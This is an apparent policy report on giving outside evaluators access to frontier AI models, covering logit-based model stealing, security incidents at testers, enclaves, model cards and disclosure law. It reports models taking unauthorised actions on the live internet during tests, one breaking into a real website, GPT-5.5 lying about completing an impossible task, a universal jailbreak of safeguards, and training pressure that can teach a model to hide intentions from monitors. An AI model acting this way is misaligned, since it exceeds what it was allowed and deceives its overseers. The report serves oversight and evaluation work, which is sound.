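| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that the widths were right and asked the team not to publish those of the two GPT-3.5 models.

The width gives a competitor a clue to a model's total size. The last layer holds only a small share of the weights, about 2 percent in the LLaMA example, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layers before it. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) uses a toy model to give a reason. In one of the model's inner layers, 1,792 of 2,048 weights could change without changing any output, so no number of questions could recover them. This doesn't prove that the same holds for a large model, but it suggests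 that the attack is a poor way to copy one.

After Carlini and colleagues warned them of the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive. Token probabilities have since become harder to get for some leading models. A post in the OpenAI user forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message that reasoning models don't support them. On Google's forum, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that the newest models did not return them, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did. The companies may have had reasons other than the attack for these changes. Many services still offer token probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found them on 23 percent of the reachable endpoints of OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models.

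Developers can give testers token probabilities without revealing the model's width. A tester who wants to compare "Sure" with "Sorry" needs the probabilities of only a few tokens per prompt, while the attack needs at least as many as the width, often thousands. So the developer can cap the number of probabilities per prompt far below the width. Carlini and colleagues doubted that caps would work for the public, because an attacker can open many accounts, but a developer knows who its testers are. Adding random noise to the logits is less useful, because Khilar could still find the toy model's width when the noise was about as large as the logits.

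### Incidents involving evaluators

Attackers have already targeted organisations that test AI. METR has described two security incidents in 2026. In one, in March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server when a software flaw turned off the login. An intruder found the server, stole a key to public models, and over three weeks used about $600,000 of free credits that the developer had given METR. METR failed to notice partly because its own tests often use huge numbers of tokens, and it could not set a spending limit on the key.

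In May, attackers used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses, possibly to get access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR accidentally left a database of test results open to queries from outside. The database was supposed to hold only data from public models, but it also held some from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found and reported the fault. The attackers had tried the same system, but METR found no sign that they discovered the fault or read anything private. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public websites from its internal systems and made its credentials expire sooner.

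In another case, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported in April that a small group in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced its limited release. The group reportedly got in using the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems.

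A model can also do harm during a test without being stolen. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 test runs with seven models, including the July hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 targeted real people. Across ten of the runs, Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions on the live internet and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had not told the models how they could use the internet, and in some runs faulty instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. AISI had no system dedicated to monitoring the tests as they ran. Its general security monitoring flagged the activity three days after it began, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm.

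In August, OpenAI (2026) described Sol's part in this and a separate incident at Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for hacking ability. Irregular had told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. The invented name of a target happened to match a real website. A model broke into the site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise.

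Both testers tightened their controls. AISI now requires a positive reason for allowing internet access. It is also adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions as they happen. Irregular paused the tests and added safeguards. OpenAI promised to review how it handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and how it agrees with testers on monitoring and on when to stop.

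None of these incidents involved white-box access. Hardly any outside testers have had that access to a closed model, so this is little evidence of how safe it would be. But the incidents do show that a developer can't avoid security problems by offering only black-box tests.

### Testers have secrets too

A developer can record the questions a tester sends through its interface. If those questions end up in the training data, even by accident, later scores become misleading. Suppose a model can solve 40 percent of a set of 100 questions, and its next version is no better but has memorised the answers to 30 of them. The new version will get those 30 right and solve 28 of the other 70, so its score will be 58 and readers would think the model had improved.

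For this reason, ARC-AGI's creators evaluated OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions from their reasoning test and kept the fully private set away from it. Questions about weapons or hacking may also be dangerous in themselves. Knowing only a test's methods can be enough to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test.

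Bucknall and colleagues call the need to protect both sides the problem of *mutual privacy*. Let P_M be what the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R_E what the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E and R_M are the same things with the roles reversed. There is a mutual privacy problem if both overlaps contain something:

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

The evaluator may need to see activations that the model's owner wants to keep secret. The owner may need to know that the evaluator is following the agreed rules, but watching the evaluator's work would reveal the test questions.

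Bucknall and colleagues argue that existing arrangements mostly protect the developer. An evaluator can ask the developer not to keep any data, but may not be able to check that it complies. Because most tests are voluntary, a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can refuse to take part.

Letting the developer watch a test can be useful. Anthropic said it could have helped METR, then called ARC, find more in an early test if it had known more about METR's approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer could get many of the same benefits by giving evaluators more information about the model. They also acknowledge that outsiders find it hard to judge a secret test, and suggest that an independent body could accredit evaluators.

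Keeping test questions secret matters most when the tester wants to reuse them. It matters less in an open-ended investigation, where the tester invents new questions along the way and help from the developer's engineers can save the tester days of work.

A neutral intermediary could see both sides' material and tell each side only what it needs to know. This takes no new technology, but the developer would have to give up some control. The intermediary would also be another target for attackers.

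### Contracts, accounts and logs

The cheapest protection is a contract that limits what testers may do with the access and requires them to delete data afterwards and report breaches. RUSI's framework adds a ban on collecting outputs to train another model. A contract gives testers a reason to be careful and the developer a legal claim if they aren't, though it can't physically stop a leak. Testers of closed frontier models already work under such contracts, such as METR's non-disclosure agreement for GPT-5.6 Sol.

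Vetting reduces the chance of hiring someone careless or dishonest. METR (2026) checks the backgrounds of new staff and trains them in confidentiality, partly through mock questioning. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is.

*Least privilege* means giving each person only the access their work requires. At METR, only the researchers on a particular evaluation can generate or read the model's outputs. Accounts can close automatically when a test ends. Charnock and colleagues also recommend logging who opened which files.

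METR's experience shows the value and limits of these controls. The researcher whose server was attacked in March had no access to sensitive models, so the stolen key gave access only to public ones. But the security measures METR had described a month earlier did not cover personal servers. In May, METR's rules for separating sensitive data failed because some of the data was in the wrong database. Records of unusual activity also helped little because nobody acted on them for three weeks.

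### Analysis through an interface

With structured access, the tester runs an analysis, such as training a probe, on the developer's servers and gets back only the results.

How well the model is protected depends on which results testers receive. Raw activations might help someone reconstruct parts of the model, while a probe score is a single number. Limiting the volume of results also makes the weights harder to steal. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so copying it under a limit of 100 megabytes a day would take 1,400 days. A million probe scores at four bytes each take up only 4 megabytes, so the limit would hardly affect an honest tester.

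Testing through black-box interfaces is routine, and some developers also offer fine-tuning through them. Deeper access has been tried much less, and it takes staff time if the developer checks each analysis. In 2023, Andrew Trask and colleagues proposed that the developer read and approve all of the tester's code. Bucknall and colleagues object that this protects the developer's secrets by revealing the tester's secrets to the developer.

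### Supervised rooms

Some material, such as design documents or large amounts of unfamiliar code, is hard to examine through an interface. The developer can show it to escorted testers in a room on its premises. Charnock and colleagues also suggest screening the testers and banning wireless connections on their devices.

A room makes it harder to copy material in bulk, but testers can still remember what they read. They have less privacy than at their own desks, since an escort may see what they look for. Escorts would also add to the security costs in the worked budget.

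In 2025 Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation the preferred format but thought it was not yet feasible. The closest recent trials may be the three-week exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI, both described in METR's *Updates*. Those exercises dealt with the companies' monitoring systems, so they don't show how well a supervised room would protect weights.

### Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs

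A *secure enclave* is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't normally look into. The developer loads the model and the tester loads the questions, both encrypted. The enclave produces a signed record of which program it is running, so both sides can check that it is running the one they agreed on. The enclave then runs the test and releases only the agreed results, such as a score. If it works as designed, the developer never sees the questions and the tester never sees the weights.

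An enclave is the most direct technical answer to the mutual privacy problem, but the approach is still at an early stage. Trask and colleagues built a proof of concept in 2024. According to Bucknall and colleagues, it could only run benchmarks, and it revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. Charnock and colleagues note that it also required everyone involved to be online at the same time. An enclave suits a fixed test better than an investigation in which testers choose each question based on the last result, and it can fail if an attacker finds a flaw in the hardware.

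A *zero-knowledge proof* lets the developer prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the weights, c = H(w), where H is a function that makes it practically impossible to find different weights with the same fingerprint. For a question x and an answer y, the developer then proves this statement:

"I know weights w such that H(w) = c and f_w(x) = y."

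Here f_w is the model with weights w. Anyone can check the proof without learning w. If the developer gives customers the same kind of proof for the answers they receive, using the same c, customers know they are getting the model that the tester examined. An ordinary version number could serve a similar purpose with far less computation, but customers would have to trust the developer to use it honestly.

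The proof does not show that the test was any good. It also does not hide the questions from the developer. Bucknall and colleagues found that two proposals from 2024 for auditing with such proofs assumed that the developer could see the whole audit.

Charnock and colleagues say both techniques probably need to become more efficient on large computations before anyone can rely on them at scale. The slowdown depends heavily on the model and the test, so a sponsor should ask for a timed trial on a model of similar size before paying for either.

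### What evaluators remember

No technique can make evaluators forget what they have learned. Charnock and colleagues are concerned that an evaluator who works with several developers may learn from one that a training method works, and later steer another towards it without meaning to.

Small disclosures can also add up. METR warns its staff that saying they don't have access to a model can reveal which models they do have access to, and that betting on public prediction markets can leak information if they may have inside knowledge of the topic. Test results showing that a certain kind of attack gets past a filter help attackers as well as customers, so testers may need to give the developer time to fix the problem before publishing the details.

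Hurel and colleagues suggest non-compete clauses as one safeguard. But qualified evaluators are scarce, and a clause that barred them from working with other developers would make them scarcer and tie them more closely to one company. Assigning separate teams to separate developers avoids this, though it takes more people.

Developers already run this risk with their own staff, who can leave for a competitor. In 2025 US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the data centres where the company trains its AI models. A few outside evaluators add little to the number of people who know a company's secrets, but they may be working at a rival the following month. A developer can therefore reasonably ask which evaluators will see its training methods and whose systems they will test next.

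## Write a model card, or judge one

A published document causes fewer security problems than access does, because the developer decides what goes into it. Nobody has to vet the readers or watch what they copy. The document is also cheap, at $66,000 in the worked budget. But readers see only what the developer chose to publish, and they usually can't check it.

### The nine parts of a model card

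The model card started as a form of one or two pages. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release one with every model, much as makers of electronic components publish datasheets. At the time, people often discovered a model's systematic errors only after it was in use. For example, commercial face recognition systems failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, who then helped show that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women.

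Mitchell and colleagues filled in a card for a program that detects smiles in photographs, condensed here:

| Part | What goes in it | The smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built it, when, which version, what type | Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1; a neural network |
| Intended use | Uses, users, and uses to avoid | Finding smiling photos or adding cartoon smiles; not for judging emotions |
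| Factors | Groups and conditions that may affect results | Age, gender, race, skin type, camera, lighting; tested only for age and gender |
| Metrics | Which errors the developer measured, and why | Four error rates, with 95 percent confidence intervals |
| Evaluation data | What the developer tested it on | The test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photos |
| Training data | What it learned from | The training portion of CelebA |
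| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and combination of groups | More false smiles for older men than for other groups |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, possible harms | Uses only public figures and infers nothing new about them |
| Caveats and recommendations | What remains untested | Race and skin type; only two genders |

A shop that wants to use the program to tell whether its customers are happy can rule the program out by reading the second row. Mitchell and colleagues accept that a company may be unable to publish much about its training data. In that case, they ask for basic details, such as how well the data covers different groups.

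### Why an average is not enough

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to break down results by group, by instrument (such as the type of camera) and by environment (such as the lighting). They also want more than one kind of error. Two of the four that they measured for the smile detector are:

false discovery rate = photos wrongly labelled as smiling / all photos labelled as smiling

false negative rate = smiling photos missed / all smiling photos

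Among the faces that the smile-detection program labeled as smiling, the share that weren't was much higher for older men than for other groups. The share of smiling faces it missed was higher for men as a whole. So an app that used the program to collect happy moments would miss some men's smiles and include too many older men who weren't smiling.

Combinations of groups matter because a program can have a high error rate for one combination even when its rates for each group look equal. Suppose the error rate is 2 percent for young men and older women, but 12 percent for older men and young women. If the four groups are equally large, the rate is 7 percent for men, for women, for the young and for the old. Mitchell and colleagues cite a real case, a failed lawsuit against General Motors in 1976. The judges reasoned that the company could not be discriminating against Black women because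 it hired many women and many Black people. But the women it hired as secretaries were white, and the Black people it hired for its factories were men.

Every further breakdown leaves fewer cases in each group, which makes the group's error rate less certain. If a developer divides 2,000 photos evenly by two genders, five age bands and six skin types, each of the 60 groups has about 33 photos. A group with 3 errors in 33 could have a true error rate anywhere from about 3 to 24 percent. A card with many breakdowns therefore needs either a large test or wide, clearly stated margins of error.

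### From two pages to two hundred

A smile detector does one thing, while a chatbot may write code, give medical advice and run other software. AI companies have therefore turned the card into a long report on everything that might go wrong. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. It has more than 200 pages, most of them on seven kinds of test:

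| Area | Pages | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | 31 | Help with biological weapons; automation of AI research |
| Hacking | 14 | Finding and exploiting software flaws |
| Harmful requests | 18 | Child safety, self-harm, political bias |
| Work as an agent | 13 | Malicious tasks, prompt injection |
| Alignment | 49 | Honesty, sabotage, hiding from monitors |
| Model welfare | 27 | What the model expresses about its own circumstances |
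| Capabilities | 40 | Programming, mathematics, office work |

The description of the training data and process is less than one page long. The June card for the previous pair of models was 319 pages long, according to the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, whose writer admits to skipping parts.

The "model version" field has also become harder to fill in. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Anthropic gives Fable extra safeguards and offers it to everyone, while only vetted users get Mythos. A hacking score for one could badly mislead a reader about the other, so Anthropic notes throughout which one it tested.

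These reports also change after publication. A day after releasing its card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic removed a quotation that had come from a different model and corrected its account of an outside evaluator's findings. In June, Anthropic fixed figures in three sections of another card that had been labeled with the wrong model's name for two days. OpenAI took 19 days to correct the misconfigured health scores for GPT-6 Astra. All three cards have a dated change log, so anyone who relies on a figure should note the date of the version it came from.

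### How to write a useful card

The steps below draw on STREAM, the best available checklist for reporting a test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. They wrote it for question sets on chemical and biological weapons, but most of it works for other subjects. It covers only the reporting, so a developer can follow it perfectly and still report a poor test.

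1. **State each claim so that a result could prove it wrong.** Name the harm it concerns, say which score would have changed your conclusion, and say whether you chose that score before the test. Be careful about what you count. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model's individual claims were 23 percent more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but that its responses contained an error only 3 percent less often, because it made more claims per response. Both figures are useful, and a developer that printed only the first would give too good an impression.
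2. **Name the exact version and its settings.** Include the checkpoint, the tools, and the limit on tokens for each task, since a low limit can hide an ability.
3. **List the safeguards that were on.** Give results without them as well.
4. **Give the number of questions, the number of runs and the uncertainty.** Print a sample question and answer, and explain the scoring. If a model did the grading, name it and say whether you checked its grades against people's. If you compare the model with humans, say who they were, since "above the human average" could refer to students or to specialists.
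5. **Say who tested, with what access and for how long.** Add how much time the company had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed about them.
6. **Say what you left out, and why.** OpenAI, for instance, reports that it ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in a hacking benchmark because of technical problems. If a detail would help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and printing that body's statement about it.

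The fourth step is easy to neglect. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 90.5 percent, plus or minus 12.9, on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks when it had five attempts at each, and that GPT-5.4 scored 71.4 percent, plus or minus 19.8. It doesn't give the number of tasks. The figures fit a set of 21, of which GPT-5.5 solved 19 and GPT-5.4 solved 15. Readers will treat the gap of 19 percentage points more cautiously if they know it amounts to four tasks. GPT-5.5's range also extends above 100 percent, a sign that the usual formula for the margin of error works badly with so few tasks.

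Here is a claim of the kind that a reader can do nothing with:

> The model handles dangerous biology questions safely.

And here is the same claim after the six steps (the details are invented):

> With its filters off, the 3 March checkpoint refused 388 of 400 questions about growing dangerous microbes (97.0 percent; 95 percent confidence interval 94.8 to 98.3). We had set 95 percent as the minimum. Two contractors with black-box access wrote the questions and ran each one once, over five days. They did not try to get round the refusals. We have withheld the questions, but a government institute has read them and confirms that they match this description.

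The second version is longer and less flattering. It shows that nobody tried a determined attack and that the true refusal rate could be slightly below the developer's minimum.

### How to judge one: the safeguards on GPT-5.5

A reader can judge a model card by turning the same six steps into questions. The launch of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 is good practice because the safeguards mattered a great deal. In one of ten attempts, the model had completed AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours. OpenAI released the model to the public anyway and relied on refusals, filters and account checks to stop criminals from using this ability.

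AISI also tested those safeguards and found a *universal jailbreak*, an attack that worked on every malicious hacking request AISI tried. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) pointed out that AISI never managed to verify the final safeguards, and concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that they worked.

OpenAI's strongest statement on the matter is that in the final version "all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from these campaigns were blocked." The campaigns are a separate set of outside tests. This is what OpenAI published about each:

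| Question | AISI's test | The other outside campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Who tested? | AISI | Experts, not named |
| Which safeguards? | An earlier configuration | Several, including the final one |
| How much effort? | Six hours to develop the attack | Not stated |
| How many requests? | Not stated; OpenAI supplied them | Not stated |
| What happened? | The attack worked on all of them | The final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak found |
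| What is missing? | A check of the final version | Numbers, names, and how hard anyone attacked the final version |

The claim covers only attacks that the campaigns had already found, so it shows that OpenAI fixed known problems, but not how long an expert would need to find a new attack. It also doesn't cover AISI's jailbreak, which came from a different test. OpenAI writes only that it made several updates to the safeguards after that jailbreak.

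Transformer is therefore right about the main point, but its article leaves out OpenAI's explanation that a "configuration issue" in the version AISI received prevented the check. That sounds more like a mistake than a refusal to let AISI look, though the explanation comes from OpenAI itself, which doesn't describe the issue. Either way, OpenAI should have sent AISI a working version and waited for the check. AISI had needed six hours to develop the first attack, so even a few extra days would have provided useful evidence.

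A careful buyer or official could rewrite the claim: "OpenAI reports that the released version stops the serious attacks its contractors found. AISI broke an earlier version in six hours, and had not confirmed that the released version was any better." GPT-5.5 was not necessarily unsafe. As Transformer acknowledges, the updated safeguards may work, and OpenAI can also ban suspicious accounts. But nobody should have treated AISI's involvement as a sign that the safeguards had passed its tests.

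The card does deserve some credit, since OpenAI itself disclosed both the jailbreak and the failed check in it.

### How complete the cards are

The most thorough measure is an annual index from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their leading model. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) used 34 indicators for the resources used to build the model, 30 for the model itself, and 36 for its use and effects. They asked companies to report on themselves, and compiled the information for six that did not.

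| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

IBM scored 95 in 2025, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36.

The drop from 58 to 41 overstates the decline in transparency. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that CRFM rewrote the indicators and made several harder to satisfy. CRFM also scored some secretive companies for the first time. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, while Amazon's fell by only 2 under the same new rules.

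Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scored o3, which newer models have long since replaced. It gave OpenAI one point out of 29 for data and computing power, for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can block it. A general sentence about "diverse datasets" from the internet, partners and users earned no points. OpenAI used almost the same sentence for GPT-5.5. For GPT-6 Astra, it kept "diverse datasets" but left out where they came from.

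The index measures how much a company discloses, not how safe its models are. A high score can come partly from details about water use or staff structure. The most worrying finding for anyone judging a test is that no company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell how much memorised answers raised the test scores.

Smaller developers have left gaps too. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model. Developers most often filled in the training section, and least often those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had thin cards or none, and downloads of those models then rose moderately. That gives developers a modest commercial reason to write good cards.

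Some model cards arrive late or not at all. In 2025, Google published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after the model became available, and xAI took about six weeks for Grok 4. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. A late card is of little use to anyone who had to decide at launch whether to adopt the model.

### What developers must publish by law

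California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and makes such delays illegal for the largest models. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. By the time they release a new model of that size, they must publish basic facts about it, such as its intended uses, its languages and any restrictions on its use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish their safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and how much outside evaluators were involved. They can do this in a system card. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

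SB 53 doesn't require a company to use outside evaluators, and a summary can satisfy it without giving sample sizes or margins of error. A card can therefore comply with the law and still fail most of the six steps.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. It will require large developers to publish information about their safety protocols.

Most model cards are weakest on training data, which the European Union's AI Act addresses. Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must publish a summary of their training data, using an official template. This includes naming the main public datasets and listing the top 10 percent of the internet domains they collected from, ranked by amount of content (small companies can list fewer). The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older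 ones. Readers can learn far more from the summary than from a phrase like "diverse datasets", but they can't use it to search the data for a particular document.

These laws also require some disclosures only to regulators. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, a review of 13 organisations, warns that new laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour private disclosure, and that progress in informing the public is uneven. Checking is also rare. In April 2026, Transformer reported that AVERI had endorsed an Illinois bill that would add checks on whether companies follow their own safety policies.

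### What the developer's own account is worth

The obvious objection to model cards is that the developer chooses the tests, comparisons and wording, and can change them from one model to the next. Before GPT-5.5, OpenAI dropped two tests of how well monitors can follow a model's reasoning, saying the grading was unreliable. For Astra, it warned readers not to compare the new scores directly with most scores in earlier cards. Each change may be justified, but together they make it hard to follow a company's record over several years. Comparing two companies is harder still, because they often run different tests.

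Developers have more reason to investigate bad results than good ones. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 for handling hateful content, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI investigated and attributed the low score to requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow. That may well be correct, but if a flaw in the test had raised the score instead, OpenAI would have had less reason to look for it.

Cards do include bad news, though, which a company that wanted only to advertise would have left out. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 in its automated alignment tests, and that it is less honest under pressure than other recent models. OpenAI included Apollo Research's finding that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29 percent of samples, compared with 7 percent for GPT-5.4.

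Publishing a model card also lets people with no access at all look for mistakes in it. Two days after the release of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, Mowshowitz (2026) went through its card section by section in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and accused Anthropic of "gaslighting" its readers about one of the risks from the model's autonomy. Readers can check that accusation against the card, which they couldn't do if only a regulator had seen it.

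Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's usefulness depends on the integrity of the people who write it. They doubted that any standard format could soon prevent misleading cards, and they recommended outside audits in addition to model cards.

Some parts of a model card deserve more trust than others. The intended uses, the version and the listed restrictions are usually safe to accept, since a developer gains little by misstating them. Scores on public tests are fairly safe once the model is on sale, because others can rerun the tests. Claims about secret tests, or about safeguards that nobody outside the company has checked, deserve much less trust, especially when the release depended on them. A bank that is buying a loan model can ask the vendor for a two-page card with error rates for each group of applicants, then spend its testing budget on the figures where an error would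 do it the most harm.

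## Share documents in confidence

A developer that won't publish how it filters its training data may still tell someone who has promised to keep it confidential. Confidential documents can therefore be much more detailed than a model card, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Reviewers can also ask questions about them. At IFP's rates, two reviewers working for a month would add about $58,000 to the worked budget's $66,000 for writing the documents, for a total of $124,000, or about a thirteenth of the cost of full access.

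When a developer shares documents in confidence, the public sees the recipient's conclusions at most. The recipient has to work out which of the developer's statements to believe.

### What the EU makes developers write down

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and to keep two other sets of documents. National authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can get one set on request. The other is for *downstream firms*, which build the model into their own products. Margoni and King (2026) describe this as a principle of proportion, in which sensitive information goes to narrower audiences in confidence and information essential to public accountability goes to everyone.

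Two annexes list the minimum contents. Both sets must describe the model's intended tasks, its architecture and size, and where its training data came from. Annex XI, for the authorities, adds the training methods, the reasons for key design choices, the computing power and energy used, and the methods for detecting bias in the data. Annex XII, for downstream firms, adds practical details such as software versions and the maximum length of an input. Developers that release their weights and other key details under a free and open-source licence are exempt from both, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

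The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a Model Documentation Form that shows who gets each item. The table fills in some of the form's fields for an invented model.

| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters (weights) | 73 billion | 50–100 billion | 50–100 billion |
| Amount of training data | 32 trillion tokens | 30 trillion tokens | – |
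| Computation used in training | 1.4 × 10^25 operations | About 10^25 operations | – |
| Training time | 80 days, and the total for all chips | 1–3 months | – |
| Reasons for design choices | Yes | Yes | – |
| How the developer obtained the data | Yes | Yes | – |
| How the developer cleaned the data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum input size | Yes | – | Yes |
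| Hardware and software needed | – | – | Yes |

Rounding a figure is a good alternative to withholding it. A downstream firm can plan its product knowing only that the model has 50 to 100 billion parameters, and a competitor that obtains the firm's copy of the document learns less than it would from the exact number.

The form collects little detail, though. It recommends 400 words on the training process and 300 on how the developer obtained its data. It has no field for test results or for the share of the data that could help someone make a weapon. For models with systemic risk, Annex XI does require the developer to document its evaluation methods, results and any adversarial testing. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, so the model in the table would qualify.

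Downstream firms have no such list of test results. But companies that sign the code promise to give them any further information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days. A firm building a loan product could use this promise to ask for error rates by group. The developer can still object that the answer would reveal a trade secret. That objection is weaker against the AI Office, because Article 53 provides for authorities to receive trade secrets and requires them to keep those secrets confidential.

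### When officials can look further

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Under Article 91 it can demand the documents and anything else it needs to check compliance. It must state the purpose and deadline of each request and warn that it can fine the company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Private reviewers cannot threaten such fines, but a fine deters false statements only if someone is likely to discover them.

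Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model directly if the documents are insufficient. If a model poses systemic risk, the office can also evaluate it to investigate that risk, without first showing that the documents fall short. It can appoint independent experts and request access through a software interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording seems broad enough for white-box access, although it doesn't mention weights.

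For high-risk systems, such as software that decides who gets a loan, Article 74 puts documents firmly first. National authorities get full access to the documentation and to the data used for training and testing, where they need it for their work. They can see the source code only if they need it to judge compliance and if tests based on the data and documents have run out or proved insufficient. The authority for a bank's loan model is normally the national financial supervisor. (The EU has postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems, so this power will matter more in later years.)

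This order protects the company's code, and the authority loses little by it when the system is a neural network. The code that runs the network reveals hardly anything about how it treats applicants, but the training data might show where a bias came from.

In return, Article 78 requires officials to request only the data they strictly need, protect it against attackers, and delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion limits what a thief could take, but it may also leave an authority with nothing to compare with the next model's documents. The code partly solves this problem, because its signatories keep old versions of their documents for ten years after the model goes on the market. The duty of secrecy also has exceptions, taken from EU trade-secret law, which protects people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

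Regulators are already familiar with sharing documents in confidence. Courts in competition cases, for example, use "confidentiality rings", which restrict sensitive documents to an agreed group of readers (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025).

### California's rule on redactions

California's SB 53 lets a developer remove passages from the documents it publishes where this is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must then describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

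A Californian reader can therefore see that something is missing and roughly why, and an investigator can later ask for the original. But SB 53 doesn't require anyone outside the company to approve a redaction. Members of the public in the EU never see most of the form, so they can't tell how well a developer filled it in.

Laws that force companies to publish also invite lawsuits. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a different law, AB 2013, which makes developers publish a summary of the data used to train generative AI. xAI argued that the law would take its trade secrets without compensation. Filing documents confidentially avoids much of this objection, because information that officials must protect can remain a trade secret.

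### What METR found in Anthropic's unredacted reports

Anthropic has voluntarily shown METR far more than the EU form covers. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage that could contribute to a later catastrophe. A small group at METR had received the full report in August, along with the version meant for the public. The group also received a draft review by an internal team, samples of data from Anthropic's alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's autonomy.

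METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR tested these documents. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant ability and that METR had seen the model's raw chain of thought. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers. It then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. By publication it had completed only one interview, in which it found no substantial inconsistencies.

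Follow-up questions were more productive. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model that is penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down, and then its reasoning can look harmless when it isn't. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A tester could hardly have discovered this by questioning the model from outside.

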